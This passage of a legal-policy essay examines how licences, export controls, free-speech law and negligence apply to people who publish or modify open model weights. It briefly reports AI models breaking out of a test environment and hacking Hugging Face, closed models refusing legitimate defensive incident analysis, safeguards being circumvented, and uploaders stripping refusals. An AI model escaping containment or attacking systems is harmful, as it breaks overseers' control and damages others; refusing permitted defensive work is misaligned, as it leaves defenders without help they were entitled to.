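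Copyright in weights is doubtful in Europe too, but the EU's database right might protect them. This right protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* suggests that it could apply to weights, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) says it could also cover a fine-tuned model's weights. The French law firm Dreyfus disagrees. Its *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026) says that a trained model is not a database in this sense and recommends trade-secret law, which cannot help a developer who has published the weights.

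Even if the database right applies, only people and companies based in the EU can hold it, so the Chinese and American developers of the strongest open models could not use it. A student in Berlin could in theory, but an afternoon of fine-tuning would probably not count as the substantial investment the right requires.

In March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled that a rival app had wrongly copied the image-transformation model of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, according to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). The court relied on unfair-competition law and held that copyright did not apply. That September, China's highest court included a dispute over model weights in a list of cases meant to guide other courts, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases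 Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). This kind of claim suits companies that compete for the same customers, but it would be an awkward way to pursue a hobbyist who sells nothing.

### What contract can still do

Without copyright, a licence can still work as a contract, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta and Stability AI make people accept their terms before downloading from the official pages, which is probably enough to form a contract in the US. If the student accepts a RAIL licence and then posts a fine-tuned version of the model without the terms, the student has broken the contract. But people who download the student's version never agreed to the terms, so the original developer has no contract to enforce against them. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing.

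American developers also face preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Some courts now apply it to contracts that forbid copying things copyright does not protect. A ban on giving medical advice is more likely to survive, because it restricts what people do with a model, not copying. A clause that sets terms for redistributing the weights looks much more like copyright. Contract law therefore seems least able to enforce the clause that a responsible-use licence needs most, the requirement that each redistributor pass the restrictions on.

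Damages are also a problem, as they were for Jacobsen. A developer who gives a model away loses no sales when someone uses it to harass people. For these reasons, Henderson and Lemley advise developers not to rely heavily on such licences and urge legislators to ban harmful uses.

### Enforcement so far

Developers have rarely gone to court to enforce their licences. After the first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted it, but eventually gave up as copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, even with clear evidence of misuse. No such suit seems to have become public since, though companies often settle licence disputes privately and a small case could go unnoticed.

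A recent dispute over attribution ended without a lawsuit. In March 2026 the AI coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. An outside developer discovered this within hours. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, and acknowledged that it should have disclosed the source. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Nobody had to decide whether a model is still a derivative work when someone other than the base model's developer did three-quarters of the training. Publicity led Cursor to disclose the source because it had a reputation and customers to lose.

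### How often terms survive redistribution

Published measurements suggest that licence terms usually get lost, although they do not all measure the same thing. In the largest study, Jewitt and colleagues (2025) collected records of 364,917 data sets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, for programs that load any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", and compared each program's licence with the model's. In 35.5% of the 362,424 links between models and programs, the two licences conflicted, nearly always because the program's licence dropped restrictions. Among models with a machine-learning licence, such as RAIL, only 0.4% of links led to a program with the same kind of licence.

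The study's 35.5% is better evidence that programmers overlook model licences than that a third of them break the law. The programs mostly contain code that fetches a model from the hub by name, so the programmers may not have passed on any weights. A programmer can reasonably put an MIT licence on their own code while the model keeps its original terms. Programs that replaced a machine-learning licence with a permissive one account for 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts. If these are not counted as conflicts, the rate falls to about 5%. The rate is 3.2% under a compatibility table from the European Commission, which has no entries for machine-learning terms.

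A second audit by the same research group, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), checked 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD for the licence documents themselves. It found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. When a model did have both, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice, whereas 74.2% of the applications on GitHub met both requirements for their own code.

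The gap between the two sites probably comes from habit. GitHub users normally add a licence file, while Hugging Face users choose a label from the page's settings. The sample included only models that had attracted some interest, named their training data and appeared in a working program, so obscure re-uploads may well be worse. These licences are also the easiest to comply with, since they only require copying a short text.

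Neither study follows weights from one uploader to the next. The closest evidence comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traced families of fine-tuned models among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Licences tended to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones as people modified each other's models. A modifier usually has no right to loosen the terms, but someone who then sees an MIT label has no reason to check whether a model two generations back carried a use restriction.

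The student in release A can avoid adding to the problem by copying the base model's licence file, notices and use restrictions into the new repository and naming the parent model, which takes ten minutes. Hubs could do most of this automatically when an uploader declares a parent model.

### Who can sue, and why release C is out of reach

Usually only the licensor can enforce a licence. A copyright claim belongs to the copyright owner, and a contract claim to someone who made the contract. If a criminal uses a RAIL-licensed model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner can sue the criminal under ordinary law, but normally not for breaching the licence. Public authorities can act under their own powers without relying on the licence. The San Francisco City Attorney did this in suing the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

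The licensor often has little reason to act, since a lawsuit costs money and a free model brings in no licence fees. Henderson and Lemley think some lawyers would take the worst cases for free. In release B, the licensor's identity is unclear because the thirty volunteers never agreed on who would hold whatever rights exist. Jacobsen avoided this problem because he held the copyright registration for DecoderPro.

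Release C combines nearly every obstacle to enforcement. If the lab published its model under a plain MIT or Apache licence, the uploader may remove the refusals and repost the result, provided they keep the notices, so the lab has nothing to enforce. If the licence did forbid harmful uses, the lab would have to show that removing refusals breaks it, which is uncertain where the licence restricts only what people do with the model. The lab would then need to identify the uploader, find a court with jurisdiction and persuade it that copyright protects weights, which is unsettled. Even if the court ordered the uploader to delete the page, other people would already have copied the model.

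A takedown notice is quicker, because the lab can send it to the hub without knowing who the uploader is. Under US law, an uploader who contests the notice has to give a name and address, which a pseudonymous person may not want to do. But the lab has to claim copyright to send a notice, and that claim might fail if anyone challenged it.

### The dispute over use restrictions

Many open-source developers reject use restrictions on principle. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that approves open-source licences, has a definition of open source that forbids discrimination against any field of endeavour, so a licence that bans military use or medical advice does not qualify. In 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI, which also requires the training code and detailed information about the data. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no settled consensus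 on how these principles apply to weights.

Use restrictions also raise practical problems. Each company writes its own list of forbidden uses, so someone who combines several models has to reconcile several lists. The lists can also be vague or serve the company's interests, as Llama 2's ban on using it to improve other models did. Chae and colleagues, who support use policies, cite a 2024 study in which Klyman argues that such rules are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the forbidden conduct is wrong. Much of the conduct that society broadly condemns is already illegal.

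Defenders reply that general-purpose weights can do more damage than most software and that a licence can help without a court case. Chae and colleagues suggest that it sets expectations, warns careful users and gives hubs and other users a standard for reporting abuse. They propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models to include a use policy and sections on outputs and training data, and suggest making users acknowledge the terms before downloading. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) take a middle position in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, arguing that openness comes in degrees and is neither good nor bad in itself.

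A licence can influence people who mean well, as the defenders say. A clinic that reads the ban on medical advice may choose another model or ask for permission. But there is little evidence that licences reduce deliberate misuse, and Chae and colleagues list measuring this as future work. The restrictions mainly burden careful users, who read the terms and avoid uses that might be banned. Banning only a short list of grave and specific harms would keep most of the benefit and burden these users less.

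### Which restrictions the Commission accepts

The dispute has legal consequences in the EU because a free and open-source licence can exempt a model's provider from most of the AI Act's paperwork. The European Commission's guidelines sort licence terms as follows.

| Licence term | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Credit the author and keep the copyright notice | Accepted |
| Distribute modified versions under the same or comparable terms | Accepted |
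| Verify users for safety, without unfair discrimination, for example by country | Accepted |
| Forbid specific uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights | Accepted if proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory |
| Allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate licence for large-scale or particular commercial uses | Disqualifies |

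Under one paragraph of the guidelines, a licence should allow use without restrictions beyond attribution and sharing on the same terms, but a later paragraph allows safety restrictions. The later paragraph is more specific, so a narrow ban on using the model to develop biological weapons should be acceptable. Requiring redistributors to repeat that ban also seems acceptable, since the Commission accepts terms that carry over to modified versions.

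Existing licences are harder to classify. A ban on all medical advice covers a hospital's supervised system as well as a fake doctor, so it may be disproportionate. Llama 2's ban on improving competing models has no safety purpose and would probably disqualify the model. Kimi K2.5's display requirement resembles a disqualifying term because it depends on the size of the user's business. However, it requires only credit, which the Commission accepts.

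The volunteers in release B could therefore publish under Apache-style terms with a short ban on weapons development and probably keep the exemption. The OSI would still not accept the licence as open source.

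## Export control and the exclusion for published technology

Export controls, unlike licences, do not depend on a private owner with the money and the will to enforce them. Governments use them to keep weapons, and civilian technology with military uses, away from foreign rivals, and can prosecute anyone who breaks them. In the United States, most of the rules on civilian technology are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The EAR govern acts such as sending a file abroad, so they apply to students as well as companies. An individual who wilfully violates them faces up to 20 years in prison.

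US export controls apply to individuals more easily than anything in the EU AI Act, but they mostly stop applying when someone publishes the weights, because they exclude most technology that is already public.

### What counts as an export

The EAR cover everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with US technology, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Sending any of these out of the country, including by e-mail, counts as an export. Sending a US-origin item from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and the same rules apply.

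An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A researcher in Boston who shows unpublished technology to a Brazilian colleague on a student visa has legally exported it to Brazil.

Most exports need no licence. BIS requires one if the Commerce Control List restricts the item for that destination, or if the recipient or intended use is restricted. Each entry on the list has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Items that the EAR cover but the list does not mention are labelled EAR99 and usually need no licence.

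It is unclear how weights fit into this scheme. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and nobody has clearly identified what that item is for weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control, because they are the model itself and anyone who has them can run it. BIS took a similar view when it put weights on the list in 2025. If a court found that weights were neither technology nor software, the EAR would not cover them, whether or not they had been published.

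### When an upload falls outside the rules

Under the exclusion, unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, lists posting on a publicly accessible website as one way to publish. Published material is not subject to the EAR, so the publisher needs no licence, whatever the destination.

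Suppose the student in release A lives in the United States. The rules would apply as follows:

1. While the fine-tuned weights are only on the student's computer, they are an unpublished item in the United States and so subject to the EAR. The company's original model is already public and therefore outside them.
2. If the student sends the new weights to a reviewer in Canada, that is an export. It almost certainly needs no licence, because the list has no entry for model weights. The student may also be able to rely on separate exclusions for fundamental research and for work sent to co-authors or reviewers with a view to publication.
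3. When the student posts the weights on a public page under a licence that allows redistribution, they become published and leave the scope of the EAR.
4. Later downloads, from any country, create no new duty for the student under these regulations.

The third step depends on how the student releases the weights.

| Form of release | Published? |
|---|---|
| Public download under a permissive licence | Yes |
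| Public download under a licence that bans certain uses | Probably, since the licence restricts use more than dissemination |
| Download after a form that accepts everyone | Probably, because any interested person can get the file |
| Download for approved researchers who may not share it | No |
| Private sharing in a group's chat channel | No, unless the exclusion for work on its way to publication applies |

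The exclusion therefore favours the least cautious kind of release. A volunteer group that vets applicants and forbids redistribution remains subject to the EAR and must consider who its foreign users are, whereas a group that gives the same file to everyone avoids both. The rule makes sense for scientific papers, where wide circulation is the goal, but it gives publishers of a risky model a reason to skip the staged release that safety guidance recommends.

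### The control on model weights and its removal

The United States has put model weights on its control list only once. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly concerned advanced chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the rule left out open-weight models, along with closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

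Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says BIS left open weights out of its controls because a model's distribution cannot be contained after publication. That is a good reason not to regulate copies already in circulation, but it does not explain why BIS left developers free to publish the next, more capable model. BIS could have required a licence for the first upload, though this would have needed a change to the exclusion for published technology and raised a free speech question.

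For models made abroad with controlled US chips, a note in the rule stated that the classification still applied after fine-tuning, quantization or other further training. The European Commission, by contrast, treats a modifier as a new provider only after a very large amount of extra training. Under the BIS note, someone abroad who compressed a stolen copy of a controlled model could not have argued that the result was a new, uncontrolled item. The note did not affect people who modified open models, because the control did not cover the originals.

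Hardly anyone had to comply with the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, but two days earlier BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091 in a new rule on chips, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control list now has no entry for model weights, open or closed.

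### The letter that took two models offline

BIS can also act without the list by notifying a particular person, in an "is informed" letter, that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. BIS has previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for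 everybody within hours.

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around the models' safeguards. The government's side called the result a serious cyberweapon risk. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for releasing the models. By September a newer version, Fable 5.1, was publicly available.

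Lawyers have questioned the order on several grounds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR concerns the risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick used the second provision to restrict users in every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

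The more basic objection is that Anthropic's customers received only answers to their requests, while the models' weights stayed on the company's servers. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of the technology, was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. By analogy, Fable's answers are not releases of Fable just because a rival could train its own model on them. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada made related arguments in a lawsuit filed on 23 June.

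These objections do not help someone who uploads weights, because the uploader sends the model itself and anyone abroad who downloads it has a complete working copy. Lutnick's letter would therefore have had a firmer legal basis if he had sent it to a developer about to publish a model.

### Whether such a letter could reach an individual

Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to inform "a person" and does not require that person to be a company. Before publication, BIS could in principle send a letter to the student in release A if three conditions were met. First, the weights would have to be subject to the EAR. If they count as technology or software, they are subject to it while they are unpublished and stored on a computer in the United States. Second, BIS would have to find an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service would use them. Third, BIS would have to know that the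 model existed.

The second condition excludes nearly all hobby releases. BIS could hardly claim that a small model fine-tuned on a student's research field would interest a foreign intelligence service. Release C looks more dangerous, but BIS would struggle to show that this one altered copy added much to the risk, because the original model is already public and a foreign service could remove the refusals itself for a few thousand dollars.

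The third condition is harder to meet in practice. BIS knew about Fable because Anthropic had launched it and Amazon had tested it. Nobody tells the government that a student is about to upload a model, and BIS would not know where to send a letter to the pseudonymous uploader in release C.

If BIS did send a letter in time, it is unclear whether the recipient would have to keep the model off the internet. The letter would cover private transfers, such as sending the file to a friend in Germany. But the recipient could argue that posting the file publicly takes it outside the EAR, so the licence requirement would not apply. BIS would answer that uploading the file also sends it abroad, and that the file is still unpublished when the upload begins.

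The wording of the regulations favours the recipient. BIS has written two exceptions to the published exclusion, one for some encryption software and one for files for making guns. Neither would be necessary if BIS could already treat public posting of unpublished material as a controlled export. Official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also stated that otherwise controlled technology or software needed no licence if the seller made it publicly available at cost. BIS has since removed those answers from this part of the regulations. A recipient with good lawyers might win in court, but few students would post the material if they could go to prison for it.

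A letter could disrupt release B more than release A. If the sponsor's data centre is in the United States, every intermediate copy of the model is an item in the United States, and the volunteers need to share these copies across borders. A letter to the American who runs the training would stop that person from sharing the work with the rest of the group. It would not automatically bind a volunteer in another country who already had a copy, so BIS might need to send more letters or issue a general rule.

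After publication, a letter would have no legal effect on the released file, because the EAR no longer cover it. *Fable & Mythos, Export Control, and the Case for Openness* (2026), by the French open-source consultancy inno3, concludes that openness protects users against this kind of shutdown. This is true of a model people already have, but less so of the next version, which its developer still has to release. The exclusion also means that the government cannot act if the published model turns out to be dangerous.

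### Encryption, and a duty that one person could meet

The United States has tried before to control files that individuals wanted to publish. In the early 1990s, it regulated the export of encryption software as if it were a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. According to the legal site Lawfare, the State Department refused permission for both the program's source code and the academic paper describing it.

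Bernstein sued and won in the district court, which held that the paper and the source code were both speech. It ruled that requiring a licence before publication was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government power to block speech before it is published. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein v. United States* is therefore influential but has no final appellate ruling.

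The relaxed rules required a notice instead of permission. Anyone who published encryption source code online had to e-mail the web address or a copy of the code to BIS and a coordinator at the National Security Agency. The code was outside the EAR as soon as they sent the e-mail.

In March 2021 BIS dropped this notice requirement for people who post programs using standard encryption methods. It kept the requirement only for "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published. The regulations still treat putting controlled encryption software online as an export unless the publisher takes precautions against unauthorised foreign downloads, but published source code that meets the conditions is exempt from this rule.

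The notice is a useful template for people who publish weights without a company behind them, because one person can comply with it in ten minutes, without a management body, auditor or representative. In a version for AI, BIS could ask the publisher of a highly capable model to send a link, the name of the parent model, the compute used and the results of any safety tests. If the notice were due two weeks before release, BIS would also learn about the model in time to send a letter.

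A notice requirement would need a high threshold. Hugging Face's summer count of up to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day would mean up to about 6,300 e-mails a month from one family of models, and hardly any of them would matter. Limiting the requirement to leading models, and to versions whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, would produce far fewer. The uploader in release C would probably ignore it, but if prosecutors found the uploader, they could then prove an offence without showing that anyone had used the model to cause harm.

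### Gun files and what happens after publication

An export-control letter can arrive too late to stop files from spreading, as happened with Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson. In May 2013 the group posted files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. Within days, the State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether publishing them required a licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files around 100,000 times, and copies spread to file-sharing sites.

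The State Department also had an exclusion for information in the public domain, but it took the position that a person needed government approval before putting controlled technical data there. BIS could try a similar argument about weights, although the text of its own exclusion has no such condition.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, refused in 2016 to suspend the restriction during the case. The judges reasoned that if they allowed the group to post its files and the government later won, the files would stay online permanently. They did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication. Several states then sued to stop it.

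In January 2020, the government published rules that moved control over most gun files to the Commerce Department. The rules included BIS's exception to the exclusion for published technology. A file that is ready to load into a machine to make a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, remains subject to the EAR even after someone posts it online. The exception does not cover books or general discussion of gun design. The rules took effect that March, but a court injunction kept the gun files under the State Department until 2021.

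BIS could write a similar paragraph for model weights above some level of capability. The rule would require companies, groups and individuals to get a licence before publication, and would settle the doubt about what BIS can do by letter. But scientists who have relied on the exclusion for decades would have to work out whether their models were above that level, and developers outside the United States could go on publishing unless BIS also extended the rule to foreign models made with American chips. The rule would also not affect weights that people had already copied, just as the 2020 rule did not remove the pistol files from file-sharing sites.

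### Whether publishing weights is speech

Any American licensing rule of this kind would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Under the reasoning in Bernstein, source code is speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas, and a researcher who publishes weights can claim to be doing the same. An essay on Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models are themselves "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they consist of. On that view, courts should apply strict scrutiny, upholding a restriction only if it is narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest.

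Opponents reply that people write source code in a language other people can read, whereas nobody writes weights or learns an idea by reading them. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The Lawfare essay *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's opinion is hard to treat as a message from one human to another, because it may be one that neither the user nor anyone at the company holds. The essay accepts, however, that some laws on AI systems and their weights could be unconstitutional.

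Courts may not have to choose between these positions. In 2001, the Second Circuit accepted that computer code was speech but upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed. A rule that singled out models able to write working cyberattacks would fit that reasoning fairly well, but one aimed at models that express certain political views would not.

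The lack of a human author weakens copyright in weights, but it does not necessarily weaken a claim to free speech. A newspaper has a First Amendment right to print a document that it did not write and does not own. Similarly, a student who publishes weights so that other researchers can check a result could base a free speech claim on that purpose, regardless of who or what produced the weights.

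The procedure for restricting releases may matter more than whether weights count as speech. Mark and Scher doubt that weights are protected, but they think that restricting the release of open models would be an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. When officials license speech, the Supreme Court has long required them to decide quickly, go to court promptly if they want to forbid something, and carry the burden of proof there.

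The June letter to Anthropic had none of these safeguards. It took effect at once, set no deadline for a decision and did not explain the evidence. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties asked what standard Lutnick had applied and whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted. A company the size of Anthropic could negotiate its way out within weeks, but an individual would be much less able to. The safeguards would therefore matter most to individuals, who have not yet received this kind of letter.

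Foreigners outside the United States generally cannot claim First Amendment protection, so a volunteer in Brazil whose American colleague received a letter would depend on that colleague to bring the case. The American could also argue on behalf of readers in the United States, who have some right to receive material from abroad.

### China's draft controls

China's export rules also matter a great deal here, because its companies publish the strongest open models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July 2026 that American officials were threatening sanctions against Chinese companies they accused of copying US models, while Beijing was considering export controls that would cover open weights.

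China's draft, published on 16 October, lists 23 AI technologies, including some connected with models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing procedure. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable and says one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

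The draft differs from the American position on both hosted access and new open releases.

| Act | United States, December 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Letting foreigners use a model on the developer's servers | Traditionally not an export, but the June letter treated it as one | Outside the controls |
| Publishing new weights | No licence; a letter might block it beforehand | Simplified licence if the technology is on the list |
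| Passing on weights that are already public | Outside the EAR | Exempt |

China's draft draws a more sensible line for preventing harm, because it distinguishes a model that is already public, which no authority can recall, from one that a developer is about to release. Under the American exclusion, publishing a model is itself what removes it from control. China's approach has an obvious drawback, since a licensing office that can stop a dangerous model can also stop a politically inconvenient one, and a Chinese student would have no equivalent of Bernstein's lawsuit.

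The draft may affect individuals outside China mainly by changing which models they can get. A fine-tuner in France needs no Chinese licence to modify a Qwen model that is already on Hugging Face. But if Chinese companies delayed their releases or kept their best models closed, fine-tuners everywhere and the uploader in release C would have weaker models to start from. Some delay is possible even before the list is final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must meanwhile register in advance.

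Uren opposes a US ban on foreign open models and cites an incident to show what defenders could lose. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the companies behind them could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

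### Controlling chips and hosted access instead

Because published weights are so hard to control, governments have concentrated on things that people cannot copy. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the most obvious one because they are physical, expensive and made by a few companies.

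The BIS rule that removed ECCN 4E091 also extended the chip controls to remote use. BIS explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that companies based in countries such as China already could not buy the best chips freely, but could rent time on them in other countries. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide a large amount of computing to such companies.

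The threshold is 12 million units, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. On the European Commission's figure for the Nvidia H100, one chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. A company limited to that many would need about ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP at the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes. The control does not apply to volunteers, and Release B, which used 64 chips for eight weeks, would fall below the threshold even if it did.

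Chip controls can therefore slow the companies that train the most capable base models without imposing paperwork on hobbyists. There is disagreement about how much they achieve. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) acknowledges that they have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open models by using its hardware more efficiently. An essay on the law and policy site Just Security finds that controls on chipmaking equipment impose costs and delays, but says they are unlikely to determine who leads in AI when open releases and fine-tuning communities spread the results around the world.

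Export controls on chips also have almost no effect on what people do with a base model once it is public. The student in release A needed one chip for an afternoon, and release C may have needed only a few thousand dollars of rented computing. No government could control chips tightly enough to prevent either release without also stopping most ordinary computing.

Controlling hosted access is more promising for the largest models. Most users of release C would have to rent a machine to run it, and the rental company could check who they were. These checks would not affect small models that fit on a laptop. They would also require clearer legal authority, since BIS's earlier advice was that remote use is not an export. According to Rozenshtein, the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export control to foreign remote access, but it was still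 pending in Congress at the end of June.

Export control is also limited, wherever governments apply it, because it regulates transfers to foreigners and so does little to stop an American who downloads release C to defraud other Americans. Another essay on Just Security makes this point about controls on open models generally. It adds that such controls would end open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. That is a large sacrifice for a rule that would leave domestic misuse to the ordinary law of crime and negligence.

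## Civil and criminal liability for publishing weights

Ordinary negligence and criminal law apply directly to individuals. A court can order a student to pay damages, or send a hobbyist to prison, even if neither has a management system. Liability arises from the decision to publish the weights, so it doesn't depend on anyone recalling them. Its main weakness is that most claims and many prosecutions come only after the harm.

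### How a negligence claim would work

Under American negligence law, someone who carelessly injures another person can owe compensation whether or not any money changed hands. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that this covers people who give weights away without a commercial motive. Product liability law, which makes suppliers pay for injuries from defective goods, almost certainly does not cover them, because it applies only to commercial sale and distribution.

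Suppose the student in release A works in pharmacology, and a user of the fine-tuned model falls ill after taking a dose it recommended. The user would have to show that the student owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the illness.

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care, so the student probably has one. Judges sometimes make exceptions on policy grounds, such as ruling that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. A court could make a similar exception for people who publish free models. The duty is much narrower for purely financial losses. If the model gave bad tax advice that cost a user $5,000, the user would usually have no negligence claim against a stranger who had published it. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to economic and emotional harm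 when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

To decide whether the student breached the duty, a jury would consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. If the student tested the model with 200 questions about doses, corrected the errors and put a warning on the page, the claim would probably fail. It would be much stronger if the student published the model an hour after training it. The benefits of an open release, such as letting outside researchers examine the weights, count in the publisher's favour. But the student could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody can predict what a model will do, because a careful person might have decided not to release it for that reason.

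Causation is harder to prove. The user must show that the student's carelessness, and not only the model's answer, caused the injury. If no reasonable test would have revealed the wrong dose, the student's failure to test did not cause the injury.

American courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This rule could help the user in release A. It would help a hospital less if a hacker attacked it with a downloaded model, because the hospital would first have to show which model the hacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that because nobody logs the use of downloaded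 copies, developers have a perverse incentive to prefer the riskier form of release.

### When a criminal comes between the publisher and the victim

A third person's deliberate crime often frees a careless person from liability for the resulting harm, but not when the likelihood of that crime is what made the person's conduct careless. In 2008, for example, the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

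This exception is a serious problem for the uploader in release C, because someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals can hardly call a harmful request unforeseeable. The student is in a better position. A poisoner might find the pharmacology model useful, but the student did nothing to make it more useful for poisoning than a textbook.

The original developer is usually further removed from the harm. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer supplies weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. The university may be liable to a patient it misdiagnoses, but the developer should not be, unless it had reason to expect carelessness. Open release weakens this argument, because the developer knows that some people who download the model will remove its safeguards.

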